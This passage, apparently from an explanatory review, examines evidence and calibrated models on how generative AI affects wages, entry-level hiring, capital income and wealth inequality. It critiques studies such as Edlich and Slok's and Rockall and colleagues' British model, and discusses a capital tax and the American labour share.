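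Beijing's technology firms also faced a regulatory crackdown from 2021, and pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods was already falling before ChatGPT. The researchers account for the crackdown, the recovery from the pandemic and the property slump using each neighbourhood's mix of industries, but they don't hold the mix of advertised jobs fixed. If a neighbourhood advertised fewer jobs for managers and more for assistants, its average pay would fall even if each job paid the same.

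### Apollo's finding about low earners

Edlich and Slok reach nearly the opposite conclusion about which workers lose. They report that real pay in American occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 6.7 percent relative to other occupations after 2022, with no clear change in employment. The fall was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and indistinguishable from zero in the highest-paid quarter. If this is right, AI has already widened the pay gap between these two groups.

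The design is too fragile to support that conclusion. An occupation counts as highly exposed if Anthropic's data show people using Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Only 11 of the 321 occupations qualify. The estimated fall shrinks to 1.9 percent with a cut-off of 40 percent, and to 1.7 percent with a cut-off of 60 percent, where it could be due to chance. The strictest cut-off gives the smallest effect, although Edlich and Slok describe the results as a gradient in which more exposed occupations lose more.

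Seven occupations meet the 60 percent cut-off, so the larger result depends on the four between 50 and 60 percent. By rough arithmetic, relative pay in those four would have had to fall by about 15 percent on average to produce that result. It would be strange if AI had hurt them so much more than the occupations where people use it most.

The results for low earners rest on even fewer occupations. The report's estimate for service workers is a fall of 24.3 percent, with a warning that the sample is small. Medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictation, appear to be the only service occupation among the 11. The report also gives an estimate for blue-collar workers, though none of the 11 seems to be a blue-collar job.

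Customer service representatives make up nearly half of the 5.8 million workers in the exposed occupations, but count as one occupation out of 11. Their real pay rose by 2.6 percent between 2022 and 2024, and data entry keyers' pay rose by 3.2 percent, compared with an average of 0.4 percent across all 321 occupations. These increases don't strictly contradict the estimate, which compares average pay since 2023 with the average for 2015 to 2022. But if an occupation's pay had been slipping relative to others since 2015, this comparison would show a loss after 2022 even if AI had no effect.

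### Why the wage results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different kinds of pay for different groups.

| Study | Pay measured | Comparison | Result for exposed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Base pay | Occupations across ADP's clients | Little difference |
| Azar and colleagues | Hourly, advertised and starting pay | Jobs in the same industry or firm | 5 to 11 percent lower |
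| Humlum and Vestergaard | Earnings | Danish workers, by use of chatbots | Little difference |
| He and colleagues | Advertised pay | Beijing neighbourhoods | About 14 percent lower per standard deviation |
| Edlich and Slok | Average annual pay | 11 occupations with 310 others | 6.7 percent lower, mostly for low earners |

The comparison group determines what else could explain the result. Azar and colleagues compare jobs within the same firm and year, so a firm that cut all pay when interest rates rose would not affect their estimate. Their results change little when they account for remote work. Edlich and Slok account only for permanent differences between occupations and for changes that affect all occupations equally, so their estimate could include the effects of rising interest rates and remote work.

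Fixed exposure scores can also become outdated because firms change what jobs involve. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to read the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure fell in 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, about 52 percent of the decline came from firms advertising fewer exposed jobs and 39 percent from firms rewriting the tasks within similar jobs. An occupation that scores high on its old tasks may therefore be less exposed now.

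Average pay also depends on who still has a job. Suppose a firm has five new recruits who earn $50,000 and five older workers who earn $60,000, for an average of $55,000. The next year it hires only two recruits, at $47,500, while the five older workers still earn $60,000. The average rises to about $56,400, even though starting pay fell by 5 percent and the firm hired three fewer recruits.

This effect can hide a fall in pay, but it doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between exposure and young workers' starting pay even when they looked at new recruits separately. ADP's records overrepresent large firms, but Azar and colleagues found the biggest falls in pay at firms with more than 250 employees, so firm size would make the disagreement harder to explain. Bonuses, the choice of industries and the comparison of jobs within firms could each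 explain part of the disagreement. The most direct test would be to apply both methods to the same pay records, which no study has yet done.

### Entry-level jobs and inequality by age

Measures of pay inequality usually include only people with jobs, so they can fall when young people fail to get hired. In a hypothetical example, a profession employs ten young people who earn $50,000 and ten older people who earn $100,000. AI then makes beginners more productive, as it did in several experiments, and their pay rises to $55,000. But firms hire only eight young people instead of ten, a drop close to the 19 percent shortfall in the payroll study.

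| Case | Average income, young | Average income, older | Ratio | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50,000 | $100,000 | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| After AI, people in the profession only | $55,000 | $100,000 | 1.82 | 0.14 |
| After AI, all twenty, if the other two earn $25,000 elsewhere | $49,000 | $100,000 | 2.04 | 0.19 |
| After AI, all twenty, if the other two have no income | $44,000 | $100,000 | 2.27 | 0.23 |

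A study of the profession would find a narrower pay gap, but income inequality among the same twenty people has increased.

Inequality by age becomes lifetime inequality if some young people never get into the profession. If every young person instead starts a year later, incomes differ more by age in any given year, but lifetime incomes remain about as equal as before. Those who never get in also miss the practice through which people acquire tacit knowledge, which seems to protect older workers. A profession that trains fewer beginners will later have fewer experts, which could raise the pay of those it did train.

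The effect on inequality also depends on which young people lose work. Many entry-level jobs exposed to automation lead to well-paid careers, so cutting them could narrow the income gap between graduates and everyone else while widening the gap between young and old. Graduates who take less exposed jobs instead may compete with less educated workers and push down those workers' pay.

The harm extends beyond graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separately examined occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree. Total employment in these occupations rose, but it fell in the most exposed of them, and the difference appeared among workers up to age 30, not just those up to 25. A few years of experience appear to protect workers less in these lower-skilled office jobs than in graduate jobs.

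## Calibrated models of wages, capital income and wealth

Pay records cover only the first few years of generative AI and leave out income from capital. Economists therefore use calibrated models to estimate long-run effects on wages and wealth. They choose the constants in a model's equations so that its results match known facts, such as each occupation's pay and employment before AI. Then they change what machines can do in the model and calculate the new distribution of income and wealth. The result shows what would happen if the model's assumptions were true, so it is not a forecast.

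### From tasks to a wage distribution

Althoff and Reichardt's model of automation, augmentation and simplification uses 19,530 tasks from O*NET, the American government's catalogue of occupations. Language models rated how much skill each task requires on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers grouped the ratings into manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills. Data on workers' test scores, jobs and wages come from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979.

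These data allow an estimate of how much less people produce when a task is too hard for them:

output on a task = time × γ × general skill × exp(−0.044 × sum of squared shortfalls)

As before, γ is people's general productivity at the task. A shortfall is how many steps a worker's skill is below the requirement. A worker produces 4.3 percent less when one skill is one step short, and 33 percent less when it is three steps short.

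A computer then works out the wage distribution for 100,000 simulated workers:

1. Workers' skills determine what they would produce and earn in each of 93 groups of occupations.
2. Workers choose an occupation by its pay, how pleasant it is and what they would learn. Changing occupation costs as much as a 29 percent pay cut that year.
3. These choices determine how much each occupation produces and what its output sells for. New prices change wages, so workers choose again, until supply matches demand.

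The effect of AI is the difference between the distributions with and without it.

Wages in the model are more equal than in reality, even before AI. The model's 90-10 ratio is 2.96, compared with 4.01 in the survey. Its top 1 percent earn 2 percent of all wages instead of 5 percent, so it is weak evidence about the very highest earners. Althoff and Reichardt point out that the model leaves out regional, racial and gender differences.

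### Simplification as the equalising force

The language models also estimated what AI could do with each task if progress were slow, moderate or rapid. In the moderate scenario, AI saves 25 percent of workers' time on the average task and lowers the required skill by 24 percent.

| AI progress | Share of tasks AI can do alone | Change in the 90-10 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 14% | −13% |
| Moderate | 22% | −24% |
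| Rapid | 37% | −33% |

Average wages rise by 28 percent in the moderate scenario, but wages at the 99th percentile rise almost not at all. The model's 90-10 ratio falls from 2.96 to about 2.25.

Average wages rise mainly because of augmentation, which alone would raise them by 22 percent. Automation alone would raise them by 8 percent, and simplification alone would lower them by 3 percent. But without simplification, inequality would rise slightly instead of falling.

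The shortfall formula explains why. If AI lowers a task's requirement in one skill by one step, a worker who was three steps short produces 25 percent more, a worker who was one step short produces 4.5 percent more, and a worker who already met the requirement gains nothing. Simplifying tasks also lets less skilled workers enter better-paid occupations, where the extra competition lowers the price of expert work.

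Automation and augmentation change relative pay much less, partly because price changes offset some of their effects. With the model's demand elasticity of 1.57, an occupation that produces 10 percent more with the same workers earns about 3.5 percent more. Workers can also move between occupations, which evens out pay further.

Simplification lowers average wages because people learn less when their work is easier. Average verbal skill in the simulated workforce falls from 3.58 to 3.34 on the seven-step scale.

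Across occupations, the model produces the pattern that Autor and Thompson describe. Engineering and science gain the largest shares of employment, and their average pay falls the most. Building cleaners' pay rises the most, while their number falls.

### How reliable the ratings are

The formula determines the direction of simplification's effect, because lowering a requirement can only help people who did not meet it. The size of the effect depends on the language models' ratings.

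Althoff and Reichardt checked the language models' ratings in several ways. In one check, two economists rated 200 combinations of skills and tasks in their own occupation, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the models'. This is reasonable agreement, but it covers only one occupation.

They also compared their estimates of time saved with 20 studies of AI at work. The estimates are about right on average but barely vary between kinds of work. The estimate is 30 percent for 17 of the 20 studies, while the measured effects range from a 65 percent gain to a 19 percent loss.

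In the moderate scenario, the ratings also never raise a task's average skill requirement. This fits the experiments in which people could submit an AI's answer as their own, but fits less well with those on Kenyan business owners and Spanish debaters, who needed judgment to use the AI's advice. The model could include tools that make a task harder. If AI made many tasks harder, it would narrow pay gaps less or even widen them.

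The best independent support comes from job advertisements. Althoff and Reichardt applied Autor and Thompson's rare-word measure of expertise to American advertisements from 2016 to 2026. Occupations that they expected AI to simplify more showed no unusual trend before 2022. By early 2026, the expertise measured in those occupations' advertisements had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations for each extra standard deviation of predicted simplification. Employers may therefore be asking for less expertise in these jobs, but this does not show that they are hiring less skilled people.

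### The cost of adopting AI

The main results assume that everyone uses AI, although less educated workers have been slower to adopt it. To allow for this, Althoff and Reichardt add a cost for training and reorganisation. They estimate it at 28 percent of output for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly and 22 percent for the quarter who learn fastest. A firm then gives AI to the slowest learners only if it raises their output by at least 39 percent after the cost of the machines, compared with 28 percent for the fastest learners.

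With these costs, the 90-10 ratio falls by 15 percent instead of 24, and average wages rise by only 0.3 percent instead of 28. AI would still make wages more equal, but mostly by redistributing pay. Since the average barely rises, pay must fall for some workers, presumably those towards the top.

The cost estimates may be too high for later years because Althoff and Reichardt inferred them from how many workers used generative AI in 2024. Use has grown since then, and they expect the costs to fall.

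### Skill at the tasks that remain

Freund and Mann's model, which gives each worker a separate skill for each of 38 kinds of task, has no simplification. Their 2026 version lets the prices of different occupations' output adjust. When a machine takes over a task, workers spend the time on their other tasks, and their pay changes by roughly

effect common to the occupation + s × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

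Here s is the share of working time that the automated task used to take, and a skill difference of 0.1 means about 10 percent. If document processing is automated and used to take a fifth of a lawyer's time, a lawyer who is 20 percent better at the remaining tasks gains about 4 percent from the change in tasks, while one who is 20 percent better at document processing loses about 4 percent.

The skills cannot be observed directly, so Freund and Mann infer them from the wages and job choices of 6,033 Americans in the same long-running survey that Althoff and Reichardt use. They assume that language models automate part of each kind of task, in line with the exposure scores of Eloundou and co-authors. Most of the automated work is information processing.

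Moderate exposure to automation raises workers' pay on average, while high exposure lowers it. People tend to choose jobs whose main tasks they do well. Automating a small part of the job gives them more time for those tasks, but automating a large part often takes those tasks away.

Outcomes vary widely around these averages. The biggest gains and the biggest losses both occur among people who stay in the highly exposed occupations. Those who lose often stay because the other jobs they could do have also become less rewarding for them. People who move into these occupations tend to gain.

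Low earners gain more than high earners overall, because AI lowers the reward for analytical skills, which are more common among high earners. But the effect is small, with average changes across the wage scale ranging from a loss of about 1 percent to a gain of about 3 percent. If workers did not shift their time to other tasks, low earners would lose this advantage.

The model is better suited to showing who gains within an occupation than to comparing occupations. Differences between occupations account for 13 percent of the variation in wages in the model, compared with 30 percent in the survey data. Its predictions are therefore less reliable for the pay gap between doctors and taxi drivers, for example, than for the gap between two lawyers with different strengths.

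### How automation raises capital income

Neither model estimates what the owners of machines gain. Althoff and Reichardt leave capital income out, and Freund and Mann assume that firms can rent any number of machines at a fixed price. In 2022, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo published a model in which automation changes both wages and household wealth.

When machines can do more tasks, firms want more capital, so its return rises. In many textbook models, people respond by saving until the return falls back to its old level. Workers then receive the long-run gains, because the added capital makes them more productive. Moll and his co-authors instead assume that some households lose their whole fortune each year, which represents bad investments, divided inheritances and obsolete technology. Because of these losses, savings never grow enough to end the scarcity of capital, and its return stays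 above its old level.

Higher returns widen wealth gaps because they compound. A household that invests £100,000 and reinvests the returns has about £293,000 after 22 years at 5 percent, or about £360,000 at 6 percent. A household that lives entirely on its wages gains nothing from the higher return.

### Wages and wealth in Britain

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) applies this model to the United Kingdom, using a survey of the wealth and income of 28,588 employees between 2016 and 2020.

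About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in occupations that the study counts as exposed to AI, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile. Exposure to routine automation is instead highest among the lowest earners, at nearly 50 percent, and is less than 20 percent among high earners. The highest earners also own the most wealth and hold a larger fraction of it than other earners do in assets, such as company shares, that gain most if the return on capital rises.

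The table shows the model's long-run changes. One Gini point is 0.01 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| | Routine automation, 1980–2014 | AI, 2014–2048 | AI that complements high earners | AI when firms choose how much to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini, points | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini, points | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Capital's share of income, points | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
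| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wages | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

In the basic AI scenario, low earners' wages rise and high earners' wages fall, so wages become more equal. But the highest earners gain more from capital than they lose in wages, so their total income still rises. Average wages barely change even though output grows by more than 10%, because nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital.

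The similar wealth results for AI and routine automation depend on the model's assumptions. Rockall and colleagues do not know how much work AI will take over, so they assume that it raises capital's share of income by 5.5 points, as routine automation did. They also assume that only 10 percent of households can invest in capital. The comparison is informative about wages, because the two technologies affect different people, but it does not show that AI will increase wealth inequality by about 7 points.

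### When AI complements high earners

Many high earners have jobs that AI may assist rather than replace. Rockall and colleagues measure this potential with an index based on a job's social and physical setting. The index rises with income up to about the 80th percentile.

In the model, the wage in each group of workers is

wage = (1 − machines' share of tasks) × (the group's weight in production ÷ number of workers) × total output

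If machines' share of a high-paid group's tasks rises from 30 to 40 percent and total output grows by 10.6 percent, the group's wage falls by about 5 percent. If AI also makes the group's remaining work more valuable, raising its weight by 10 percent, the wage rises by about 4 percent instead.

Because the weights must add up to 1, a gain for one group lowers the weight of others. In this example, a low-paid group whose tasks do not change would gain 10.6 percent without complementarity, but only about 5 percent if its weight fell by 5 percent. The wage Gini therefore falls by 0.22 points instead of 1.73.

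If the effect of complementarity grew in proportion to its strength, making complementarity about 15 percent stronger would eliminate the fall. The index was not designed to measure productivity, so an error of that size is easily possible. The model therefore gives little reason to be confident that AI will make British wages more equal.

Rockall and colleagues also tried a version in which complementarity makes the whole economy more productive. Output then grows by 12.2 percent and average wages by 1.6 percent, but both Gini coefficients change exactly as they did before.

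### When firms choose what to automate

In the basic scenario, firms use a machine wherever one can do the task. In practice, they also compare its cost with the wages it would save, so they have more reason to automate highly paid work. Software that costs £30,000 a year and takes over half of a job is worth buying if the job pays £80,000, but not if it pays £40,000.

Rockall and colleagues add this choice and assume that the cost of adopting AI falls by 80 percent, as the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots did in Britain between 1980 and 2014. Firms then adopt far more AI than in the basic scenario. The wage Gini falls by more than twice as much because high earners lose more work, and the rise in the wealth Gini nearly doubles because firms need more capital.

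This version leaves out complementarity, so it combines stronger incentives to replace high earners with the assumption that AI does not make their remaining work more valuable. Both lower top wages, so the larger fall in wage inequality may reflect this combination more than the actual effects of AI.

### A 15 percent tax on capital

Governments could tax the extra capital income and share out the revenue. Rockall and colleagues simulate a 15 percent tax that funds an equal payment to every household. The table compares each outcome with the outcome under the same technology without the tax.

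| Effect of the tax and payment | With routine automation | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini, before the payment | −0.34 points | +0.70 points |
| Gini of wages plus the payment | −3.83 points | −3.44 points |
| Wealth Gini | −2.12 points | −3.74 points |
| Output | −15.5% | −26.9% |
| Average wages | −8.7% | −11.8% |

The tax makes wages less equal in the AI scenario, because firms automate less of the high-paid work and low earners lose some of the productivity gains. The payment more than makes up for the lowest earners' loss. The tax offsets only about a quarter of the rise in wealth inequality, leaving the wealth Gini almost 10 points higher than before AI.

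The 26.9 percent loss of output is surprisingly large. AI raises output by 20.7 percent in this model, and a loss of that size from the higher level would leave output about 12 percent lower than before AI. In a textbook model, raising the cost of capital by 15 percent reduces long-run output by only about 8 percent, assuming a capital share of 37 percent, which is roughly what the simulated tax revenue implies.

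Rockall and colleagues attribute the larger loss to firms adopting less AI and using too little capital for other tasks. But the tax lowers capital's share of income by only 1.6 percentage points, after AI raised it by 10.2. The result supports the view that a capital tax can discourage useful investment, but the 26.9 percent figure depends too much on this model to guide tax policy. A progressive tax on wages would not make machines more expensive, but it also would not reduce the growing gap in capital income.

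### The American labour share in 2026

Employee pay and benefits now make up roughly half of gross domestic income in the United States (all the income earned from producing the country's output), a smaller share than in the late twentieth century. This decline might suggest that the scenarios in which capital's share rises are coming true.

AI may have contributed to the decline, but this figure alone cannot show how much. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for 1980 to 2016 suggest that older forms of automation were reducing the labour share in many industries decades before generative AI. Weaker unions and firms' growing market power can also reduce it. Part of any recent fall could be temporary, because profits often grow faster than pay when the economy is strong.

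The measured labour share also depends on how statisticians define income. It counts only employees' pay, so it excludes a self-employed taxi driver's earnings. If a firm replaces employees with contractors, the measured share falls even though people still do the work. Gross domestic income includes the value that equipment loses through wear and obsolescence. Computers lose value quickly, so heavy spending on them can lower the measured share even if their owners make no profit.

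AI can also raise capital income without automating any tasks. Companies that make chips or rent out computing power profit from the AI building boom whether or not their customers replace workers. Better evidence of automation than rising capital income would be a fall in the labour share in the industries and firms that had shifted the most work to AI, compared with similar ones that had not.

### Assumptions that decide the direction

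All three models of AI contain scenarios in which wages become more equal, but they reach this result in different ways, so they agree less than they seem to.

| | Althoff and Reichardt | Freund and Mann | Rockall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason wages become more equal | AI lowers the skill that tasks require | Analytical skills lose value | AI takes over high earners' tasks |
| Can workers change occupation? | Yes, at a cost | Yes | No |
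| Can workers learn new skills? | Yes | No | No |
| Return on capital | Not studied | Fixed | Rises |

Rockall and colleagues (first column) find that automating high earners' tasks makes wages more equal, while Althoff and Reichardt (last column) find that automation has little effect on inequality. One likely reason for this conflict is that workers in Rockall and colleagues' model of Britain can't leave an occupation that loses tasks, so they bear the whole loss. Workers in Althoff and Reichardt's model of the United States can leave, which spreads the loss across other occupations.

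Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, treat the ease of changing occupation as the main influence on how much workers gain or lose. In their model, cheaper machines help the workers who use them if customers respond to lower prices more strongly than firms substitute machines for people, and hurt them if the reverse is true. RF Berlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* reports their finding that poorer groups gain more from generative AI on average than richer groups, unlike in earlier technical change.

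In Freund and Mann's model, whether automation narrows or widens pay gaps depends on which of the 38 kinds of task machines take over. AI that also took over physical work could therefore have a different effect from the language models they study. A fall in the value of analytical skills is only a rough guide to the effect on pay gaps, as its correlation with larger gains for low earners is 0.24.

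All three models also assume that everyone has a job, so they cannot capture a fall in hiring like the one in American payroll data. They would count a young person who never gets into a profession as someone with a different job.

The rise in wealth inequality depends on capital being scarce and on who owns it. Suppose two workers earn 80 and 20, and automation moves a tenth of their wages to the owners of machines. If the higher earner owns all the machines, their incomes become 82 and 18, and the ratio rises from 4 to 4.6. If they each own half the machines, their incomes become 77 and 23, and the ratio falls to 3.3.
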